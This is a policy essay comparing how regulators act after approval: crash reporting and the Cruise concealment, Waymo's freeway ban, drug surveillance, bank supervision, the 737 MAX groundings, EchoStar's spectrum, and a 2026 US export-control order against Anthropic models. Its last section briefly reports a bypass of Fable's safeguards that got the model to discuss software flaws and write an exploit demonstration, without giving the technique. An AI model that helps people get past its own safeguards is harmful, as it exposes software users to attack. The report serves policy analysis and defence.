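Under the 2021 order, a company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The time limit for reporting starts when the company has "notice", which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines as information from any source in any form, even a news story the company hasn't verified. Failing to report fully and truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company can ask it to withhold the narrative, which is often the only part that explains what the car did.

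The 2025 amendment took effect that June and relaxed several terms:

| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a collision involving a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Air bag deployment only | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Tow-away only | Report within five days | Report within five days, but only for driverless systems |
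| Other crashes of driverless systems | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the crash meets certain other criteria |
| No crashes that month | Confirm that there were none | No report |

NHTSA said the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency immediately about notable crashes. NHTSA estimated that complying with the amended order would take the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

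The longer deadline makes sense if nobody at the agency reads the reports on the first day. But a company with something to hide is the least likely to telephone voluntarily. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports, which NHTSA had found confusing. Investigators can sometimes spot a false account of a crash by comparing it with another, so it helps that a second company must still report if it has materially different information.

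These reports can lead to action fairly quickly. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that began in May 2026 after 16 reported crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes without keeping a safe distance. The company said its crashes per mile had fallen, which nobody can check from a list of crashes alone.

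### Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), unlike NHTSA, decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service. In 2023 the deployment rules required companies to report safety defects, but Justia's *California Code of Regulations* lists no section on reporting collisions among those rules.

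At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing, and she fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software had wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision, so the robotaxi tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

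The next day, Cruise showed a video to the DMV and the highway patrol. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video ended when the car first stopped and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the missing footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits.

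The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. If Cruise asked for a hearing, the department would have to hold it within 21 days, but the suspension would stay in force while Cruise waited. Makena's maker, by contrast, could keep selling the drug during its two-year wait for a hearing.

GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. According to Cruise, they found that staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging themselves. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that some employees knew about the dragging and had not told the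 colleagues who briefed regulators. The investigators also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, so the firm's finding on intent deserves some caution. The firm's account of the video also conflicts with the DMV's. In both accounts, officials depended on footage that Cruise controlled, and nobody from the company told them the most important fact about it.

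Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, though its 30-day report mentioned it. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which separately licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The next month GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

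### The reporting rule or the permit

The permit suspension mattered more than the penalties. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise, and the first came eight months after the collision. The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless cars in California at once, and Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later. GM attributed its eventual exit to the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only cause. But it set Cruise back more than a year while Waymo, its main rival, kept growing.

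NHTSA had a detailed reporting rule but no permit that it could suspend. The DMV could suspend a permit, but its rules did not require companies to report collisions of deployed cars, so it relied on a general ban on misrepresenting safety information. That ban worked because it covered any omission that gave a false picture.

Still, the DMV could act only because it found out what had happened. Cruise answered to several agencies, and when officials compared their information, they found that it differed. If Cruise had answered only to the DMV, the department might have waited much longer to learn the rest of what happened.

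A duty to hand over the complete footage would have helped much more than a faster deadline, since Cruise met the DMV the day after the accident.

### California's new duties

California's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. Before deployment, companies must now drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, or 500,000 at each stage for heavy trucks, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the voluntary safety assessments that NHTSA has encouraged for nearly a decade, which do not need its approval.

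The reporting duties address several weaknesses that the Cruise case exposed. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to send the department their full federal crash reports on the federal timetable. If NHTSA revokes the federal reporting order, the June 2025 version continues to apply in California. This is useful because the federal order lasts only three years, though Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* described a plan to make it permanent.

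Companies must also report their mileage every quarter, which lets the DMV calculate crash rates. If they had no collisions, they must say so, so a company can't hide a crash without making a false statement.

The DMV can demand information after a credible report from another agency or a member of the public, including one posted online. It can also ask for video and sensor data, and can suspend a company for misleading answers. However, the company only has to certify that its recorder keeps sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, and the rule on recorders doesn't guarantee that there will be footage from that period for the DMV to request.

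The DMV also gets information from police officers. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. If they stop the car, they leave the notice inside or give it to the company's representative, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. In these cases the DMV relies on the company to hand over evidence against itself. Officers who issue a notice without stopping the car must send the DMV a copy directly, and requiring this for every notice would make sense.

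The DMV can now impose restrictions short of a full suspension. For example, it can reduce a company's fleet or bar its cars from freeways, as it did with Waymo in November 2026 (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Having more options makes reports more useful, because the regulator can act on a moderately worrying report without ordering a full suspension.

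### Side effects that nobody reports

Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors, nurses and patients to report suspected side effects. In the United States, drug companies must report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them. But most health professionals have no duty to tell the company or the FDA about such reactions, so a company can comply fully and still report very little.

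In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir published a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of adverse drug reactions reported voluntarily with the number that researchers found or expected by other means, such as monitoring patients in hospital. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent. In studies of serious reactions to particular drugs, it was still 85 per cent.

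Severe drug reactions can go unreported even when they are hard to miss. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of about 4 per cent of them, or roughly 27. Low reporting isn't inevitable, since one Australian hospital centre filed reports for 71.6 per cent of its patients with severe skin reactions.

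A regulator can sometimes detect a problem from very few reports. If a new drug caused 27 cases of peeling skin, the FDA would probably notice. But if the drug slightly increased the number of heart attacks, 27 reports would go unnoticed among the heart attacks that patients would have had anyway. Insulin users often have low blood sugar, so harm from the faulty insulin program would also be easy to miss. At a 6 per cent reporting rate, the 900 admissions would have produced 54 reports over the winter, and few of the doctors would have had reason to mention the update.

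Changes in the number of reports can also mislead. If doctors reported 4 per cent of cases one year and 8 per cent the next, perhaps because of a newspaper story, the number of reports would double without any increase in harm.

Congress responded to these weaknesses in 2007 by telling the FDA to build a system of active surveillance, now called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records and run the FDA's queries on them, so the agency can compare patients on different drugs without collecting everyone's files. In an early test of the pilot version, the FDA studied dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, after doctors sent in many reports of serious bleeding. The records showed no higher rate of bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding from a new drug. A later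 FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted for more differences between the groups, found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran, but fewer strokes and deaths.

Active surveillance lets the FDA check reports and calculate rates, which voluntary reporting can't do. But someone still has to decide what to look for. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review, argues that health-record systems and AI do not replace doctors' reports, because many discoveries begin when a doctor decides that an event may be important. Insurance records tend to arrive months after the treatment. A query of those records might have found the insulin program's November fault in the spring, no earlier than the researcher did.

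### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's regulator knew about many of the bank's problems before it failed, so better information alone would not have saved it. Examiners inspect a bank's books and interview its managers, so they don't have to wait for the bank to report a weakness. When they find one, they issue a supervisory finding to tell the bank to fix it.

The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank's holding company from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* puts the number of open findings at about three times that of similar banks. Supervisors began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion.

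The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first in a review published that April and led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they identified. The supervisors' findings were therefore incomplete as well as slow to produce results. The count of 31 findings is also a poor measure of severity, because one finding about a run on deposits may matter more than thirty about paperwork.

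American banking law does prescribe some next steps, but they depend on how a bank's capital is measured. Since 1991, regulators have had to impose set restrictions on a bank as its capital falls below fixed thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank did not trigger them in time because the rules let it ignore most of the fall in its bonds' market value when calculating its capital.

The open findings had no comparable trigger. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance telling supervisors to consider both forward-looking risks and financial indicators. Such guidance might improve their judgment, but they would still decide when to act. The Fed could have adopted a rule that any serious finding left open for six months would go to a senior official, who would have to either impose a restriction or sign a statement explaining why not. The official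 might still have chosen to wait, but would have had to decide by a known date.

### Turning a report into a decision

A report gives a regulator leverage only if someone can check it and a specific person must read it and act by a set date. The insulin program's licence could require the maker to send the dose log for every hospital admission to a named officer at the agency. Hospitals would separately send the officer a monthly count of admissions. If that count passed twenty, or differed from the maker's by more than 10%, the maker would have to restore the old formula within a day unless the officer recorded a reason for waiting.

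The officer would need an engineer who could read the logs and a deputy to cover holidays. The agency would also have to accept some unnecessary reversals, which is reasonable here because the old formula works.

### Penalties and candour

Airlines, hospitals and technology companies often argue that harsh penalties make people hide their mistakes. Whether this is true depends on what the regulator punishes. Suppose an accident will cost the holder L if the regulator hears about it, through lost business or a suspension. If the holder keeps quiet, the regulator discovers the accident anyway with probability s and adds a penalty F for the silence. Reporting is cheaper if

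L < s(L + F)

The table shows the penalty needed when L is $10 million. In the last column, the regulator halves the loss for a holder that reports promptly.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed for silence | Penalty needed if prompt reporting halves the loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | Over $40 million | Over $15 million |
| 50% | Over $10 million | Any penalty |
| 80% | Over $2.5 million | None |

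The objection is partly right, because a harsher penalty for the accident itself raises L and makes silence more attractive, though a harsher penalty for silence makes it less so. Independent checking reduces the need for either. Raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 per cent cuts the necessary penalty by three-quarters.

The calculation does not account for honest mistakes. A company that fears punishment for any error may have lawyers rewrite every report before sending it. NHTSA's order addresses this by requiring companies to report what they know at the deadline and letting them add or correct details later. California's rules make "incorrect or misleading" information a ground for suspension but don't specify whether honest mistakes count, so the DMV should probably explain how it will treat prompt corrections.

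People also fail to report for reasons other than fear. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals didn't know how to report a side effect. A shorter form and a telephone number might help them, but immunity would not.

The best-known success of protected reporting is in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to warn TWA's pilots. Since 1976 pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional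 violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

NASA has no power to suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have less reason to distrust it. A similar scheme for driverless cars could let employees report problems without going through their managers. It might have given the Cruise employees who knew about the dragging another way to report it. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for a serious injury by reporting it, and reports without names are harder to verify.

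A regulator that promises not to punish should keep its power to correct the fault. If the insulin maker promptly reported the first few hospital admissions, the agency could waive the fine and still order the company to restore the old formula the same day.

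## Suspension, limits on growth and withdrawal

The agency could order the insulin program's maker to restore the old formula, which would be one of its mildest options. It could also bar the program from hospitals, stop the maker from signing up new patients, suspend the program until the maker fixed it, or withdraw the approval permanently. Each step takes more away from the approval holder, and usually from the people who use the product.

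Whether a regulator will use a measure depends on its severity, but also on who has to prove what, whether the product stays in use during the dispute, and how long the measure takes to impose and lift. Even a severe measure can be easy to use if it will end soon, and a mild one can last a long time because nobody has to end it.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a driverless-car permit, and it had acted against just two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In August 2023, two months before the dragging accident, Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV wanted a milder measure than suspension but had no power to order one, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

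The April rules let the department restrict part of a company's operations. It first used them against Waymo, in a case that began that spring. In May, several Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways. According to its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. It resumed public freeway rides in late July.

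The problem recurred after the fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any freeway in the state, and it announced the ban six days later.

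The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported. Under the April rules, the DMV can restrict a permit immediately, without the usual 30 days' notice, if it finds an imminent hazard. Waymo had five days to request a hearing but, as in Cruise's case, a request would not have paused the order. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

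The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a federal recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. It still had no permanent fix at the end of the month, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

Meanwhile Waymo's city service continued, with more than half a million trips a week nationwide. Some passengers had longer journeys, but nobody lost the service altogether. This made D small in the withdrawal rule, so the DMV didn't have to wait for an injury before acting.

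The California DMV could probably have gone further. Its rules also allow it to immediately suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software, which after 19 November seems to have included all of Waymo's. Leaving the city service alone made sense if the danger was confined to freeways, but a freeway ban does not address Waymo's problems elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a new federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had fixed the problem.

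### Wells Fargo's asset cap

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because its employees had opened many accounts without customers' permission. Managers had set sales targets that many employees could not meet honestly. The bank later raised its estimate of possibly unauthorised accounts to 3.5 million, and other abuses emerged, including charging borrowers for car insurance they didn't need.

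On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The Fed measured assets as an average over two quarters, so a brief surge in deposits would not breach the cap. It said the bank had pursued growth without managing the risks, so the cap restrained the growth that had caused the problems.

Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit plans to improve its board's oversight and its management of compliance and operational risk. After the Fed approved the plans, the bank had to carry them out and have an independent reviewer check the results. The bank had to prove that it had changed, whether or not the Fed could prove that more growth would harm customers.

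Existing customers hardly noticed the limit. The bank could still take deposits and make loans as long as its total assets stayed under the limit, and it could make room by selling other assets or turning away large corporate deposits. Closing the bank, or even one of its main businesses, would have disrupted millions of households that had done nothing wrong.

A cap also becomes more expensive for the holder the longer it lasts. If a bank with assets A would otherwise have grown at a rate g, then after t years the cap has kept it smaller by

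A[(1 + g)ᵗ − 1]

If A is $1.95 trillion and g is 4 per cent, the gap is $78 billion after one year and about $620 billion after seven. Delay therefore hurts the holder, rather than helping it as in Collingridge's dilemma. The number of dependent customers stays about the same.

Even so, Wells Fargo spent seven years and four months under the cap, though its managers had first hoped to satisfy the Fed within about a year. The Fed rejected their early plans, and the bank changed its chief executive twice before the Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025. Over the same period, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion.

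The cap put pressure on the bank's managers but didn't directly protect its customers. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over failures that included wrongly repossessing cars and mishandling mortgages. Some of that conduct had continued while the cap was in force. A regulator that caps growth therefore needs separate orders to stop harm to existing customers.

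### Grounding the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made the plane's MCAS software push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual.

The FAA's emergency directive of 7 November gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual. Pilots already had a procedure for a tail control that moved when it shouldn't, which included switching off the motor. The FAA thought pilots who recognised the problem could handle it. It also expected Boeing to change the software within months, and investigators were still working on the causes of the crash.

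In its own risk assessment that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which was more worrying than the directive suggested. But the estimate covered some 45 years and as many as 4,800 aircraft, which works out to roughly one crash every three years. With fewer than 400 of the planes flying at the time, another crash before the new software arrived looked unlikely. In the withdrawal rule, the FAA's p was small and its D was large.

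The estimate assumed that only about one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but were flying too fast to move the control by hand and switched the motor back on.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane. It did so on 13 March, citing satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

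That order shifted the burden of proof from those who thought the plane was unsafe to Boeing, which had to show that it was safe before it could fly again. The FAA lifted the order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often the software could act. Airlines had to install the changes and train pilots in a simulator before each plane could carry passengers again. Boeing put its losses at around $20 billion.

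The FAA never revoked the design approval, and it didn't need to, because the grounding stopped the flights and gave Boeing a strong reason to fix the plane. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, but most airlines had other aircraft they could use. A regulator can hardly count on such alternatives when everyone relies on one product.

### Boeing's production cap

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators later concluded that workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the four bolts that held the panel in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft on 6 January. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines began flying the planes again that week.

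That same day, the FAA refused to let Boeing raise its output of 737 MAX aircraft above 38 a month. Inspecting the panels dealt with the planes already flying, but the missing bolts suggested that the factory was making mistakes and would probably make more if it sped up. In February the agency gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan to improve its quality control. The FAA and Boeing then tracked measures such as hours of rework, shortages of parts and jobs finished out of sequence. The FAA set no date for ending the cap.

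The limit made little difference to output for more than a year. Boeing delivered 265 of its 737s in 2024, or about 22 a month, because it had slowed the line to fix problems and its machinists went on strike for seven weeks. It didn't reach the limit of 38 a month until the middle of 2025. The FAA raised the limit to 42 that October, nearly 21 months after imposing it.

*Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) put 737 MAX output at between 42 and 47 a month in June 2026. Since then, the main obstacle to raising output seems to have been Boeing's own supply of parts. Its chief executive said that output was taking longer to settle at 47 because wing production had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The company is aiming for 52 a month in 2027. Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before its new assembly line can begin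 deliveries and speed up production, as *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in late November.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the production cap, because Boeing also had inspectors in its factories, a criminal case over the earlier crashes and angry customers. The cap's clearest effect was to stop Boeing from speeding up production before the FAA was satisfied in order to relieve its cash shortage. The cap also hurt airlines, some of which had to cut their plans because they lacked new planes.

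### EchoStar's unused frequencies

Mobile licences in the United States usually require the holder to build a network by set dates or lose some or all of its rights. Such deadlines were also meant to preserve competition after T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, which reduced the number of national mobile carriers from four to three. The Justice Department had agreed to the merger on condition that the satellite-television company Dish could buy Sprint's prepaid business, Boost Mobile, and become the new fourth carrier.

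Dish promised the FCC that its 5G network would reach 70 per cent of Americans by June 2023, and accepted penalties of up to $2.2 billion if it failed. It met that target, which counted the people living within range of a signal, but Boost, its mobile service, shrank from more than nine million customers when Dish bought it to about seven million at the end of 2024. Dish had by then become part of EchoStar, a heavily indebted company with the same controlling shareholder. In September 2024, FCC staff gave EchoStar more time to meet its later deadlines in exchange for new commitments.

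On 9 May 2025 the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, told EchoStar that the agency would examine whether the company had met its obligations and was actually using frequencies meant partly for satellite service. SpaceX, which wanted access to those frequencies, had complained that they were nearly idle. EchoStar said the uncertainty had frozen its plans for the network. It withheld interest payments on its debt and considered bankruptcy. In June President Trump urged EchoStar and the FCC to reach a deal.

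EchoStar agreed on 26 August to sell frequencies to AT&T for about $23 billion, and on 8 September to sell others to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The FCC then closed its inquiry without cancelling a licence or deciding whether EchoStar had broken the licence terms.

This succeeded in getting idle frequencies into use. In four months, the FCC achieved what it had failed to achieve through years of deadlines and extensions. AT&T had equipment ready, and by November it was using some of the frequencies at around 23,000 sites under a lease. Boost's customers kept their service throughout. Cancelling the licences would probably have led to years in court, as Ligado's case suggests.

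The obligations failed to create a fourth national carrier. EchoStar began shutting down its own radio network and moved Boost's customers onto other companies' networks, mainly AT&T's. Boost can still compete on price, but it now depends on a rival for its signal. The FCC could force EchoStar to build or sell, but it couldn't make millions of people choose Boost. A condition on market share would not have solved this, because EchoStar could not have met it by effort alone. The Justice Department probably asked too much of a new entrant from the beginning.

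The terms of EchoStar's exit were also generous. It was due to receive about $40 billion in cash and SpaceX shares. If the FCC had taken back the frequencies and auctioned them, the Treasury would have received the money. Other license holders may conclude that leaving frequencies idle is a reasonable investment, provided they sell before the FCC finishes its inquiry.

### Whether partial measures came sooner

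The regulators did not cancel any of these four companies' approvals. They used narrower or temporary measures, and most acted much faster than the FDA did with Makena, which stayed on sale for four years after its trial failed.

| Measure | Time to impose it | Who had to prove what | Did existing users keep the product? | Time to relax or lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo freeway ban | 2 days after the Burlingame incident | Waymo: its cars can handle construction zones | Yes, except on freeways | Still in force at the end of November 2026 |
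| Wells Fargo asset cap | 17 months after the first settlement | The bank: better governance and risk controls | Yes | 88 months |
| 737 MAX production cap | 19 days after the panel blew off | Boeing: better quality control | Yes | Nearly 21 months to the first increase |
| 737 MAX grounding | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | Boeing: the redesigned plane is safe | No | 20 months |
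| Threat to EchoStar's licences | Years after the frequencies fell idle | EchoStar: it had met its obligations | Yes | 4 months |

The comparison gives only moderate support for partial measures. The Waymo ban came before anyone was hurt, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX after 346 deaths. But the Wells Fargo cap was slow, and the Waymo ban looks less prompt if measured from the May incidents. Suspensions can also be fast. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 in a day, well before it capped production, and Cruise lost its driverless permits within 22 days of its accident.

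How easily the regulator could foresee an end to the measure seems to have mattered as much as the measure's severity. In January 2024 the FAA knew that airlines could inspect a panel within hours. In November 2018 it had no finished software, so a grounding might have lasted indefinitely. Regulators that want to act early may therefore benefit more from preparing a way for suspended products to return to service than from adding milder penalties.

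The 737 MAX also shows how a mild measure can delay a necessary one. Because it had warned pilots, the FAA felt it had dealt with the risk. But it had no partial measure that would have protected passengers, since every flight depended on the same software. A partial measure may be too weak when a fault affects every unit and could kill hundreds of people at once.

### Slow release, arbitrary numbers and bargaining

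Regulators face little pressure to end a measure that hurts few customers. The 737 MAX grounding affected airlines and travellers every day, so the FAA had to keep explaining its progress. Hardly anyone outside Wells Fargo suffered visibly from the asset cap, and a Fed official who lifted it early would have been blamed for the next scandal. The bank was responsible for some of the cap's 88 months, but outsiders can't tell how many because the Fed keeps most of its supervisory work confidential.

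A measure can also be lifted too soon. Waymo was back on freeways about five weeks after its May incidents, and by October its cars were driving into closed lanes again. California DMV's rules require the department to lift a restriction once it is satisfied, but they don't set a deadline for its decision or specify how much evidence is enough. A deadline would help Waymo, and everyone else would benefit from a minimum number of test miles through real construction zones.

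The thresholds are also fairly arbitrary. Wells Fargo's cap of $1.95 trillion was the bank's size at the end of the previous year, and Boeing's limit of 38 planes a month was the rate it had been working up to. Nobody had calculated that either number was safe. A rough number may be good enough for a temporary freeze, which is meant to stop things from getting worse while the holder fixes the cause, but it becomes harder to defend as the years pass. A fixed cap can also restrict useful activity. In April 2020, the Fed had to exempt emergency loans to small businesses from Wells Fargo's limit.

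The most serious objection to these powers is that regulators can use them to bargain. A regulator that can stop a company from growing, or threaten its licences without reaching a decision, can offer to relent in return for concessions. Some of EchoStar's frequencies went to the company that had complained about it, after the president had taken an interest, and no court reviewed whether EchoStar had done anything wrong. The deal may still have been good for mobile users, but a company with worse political connections might have received a worse one, and the public would have no written decision to compare it with.

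The Fed handled this risk somewhat better. Under pressure from Senator Elizabeth Warren, its chairman agreed in 2018 that the full board would vote on lifting the cap, so staff could not end it quietly. Politics can still influence a vote, but each board member is accountable for how they voted.

Lifting a restriction in stages deals with several of these problems. The FAA raised Boeing's production limit from 38 to 42 aircraft a month, and could watch the factory at the higher rate before allowing more. California's DMV could do something similar, because it can require a safety driver as a condition of operating. Waymo could return to freeways with a driver in the seat, then without one on a few roads. If a car entered a closed lane, the DMV would move the company back one stage instead of taking it off every freeway in the state.

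## What governments can do to an AI model after its release

California's DMV can let Waymo back onto the freeways in stages because nobody may run a driverless car in the state without a permit from the agency. No American law requires a permit to release an AI model. When federal officials wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, they used export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes.

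They could act quickly because these were hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. This lets the developer cut off every user within hours. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, and the developer can't recall those copies.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". This first outside release may come well before the public one.

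The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary review could miss risks if major developers declined to take part or the review period was too short. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials met their 1 August deadline for writing the detailed framework, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely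 missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October.

Governments have a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because developers who knew them could train models to do badly on them. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker, because investors need to know it in advance.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that use it to defend software against attack.

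On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He gave no basis for the restrictions but threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

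Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

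The government said it feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Its concern began when Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how much this mattered. The company found that several older and weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could also produce the one demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

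Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison. The government has not published its evidence. If Anthropic is right, restricting Fable prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. One of the models it tested, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese developer that the order does not cover.

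However, a narrow bypass found within days of release could be a sign that someone will find a broader one. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such techniques. That made a short pause to retest the safeguards defensible. Officials may also have tried a milder approach first, as Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

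The order's breadth is harder to defend. The Commerce Department was worried about foreign military and intelligence agencies, but it wrote a restriction that Anthropic could obey only by cutting off every user. An order to block the relevant hacking tasks until the new filter was ready would not have affected most users.

The case is also only weak evidence that a government could switch off a widely used model. Fable had been on sale for three days, and its users could go back to the models they had used the week before. D in the withdrawal rule was unusually small and would probably have been much larger a year later.

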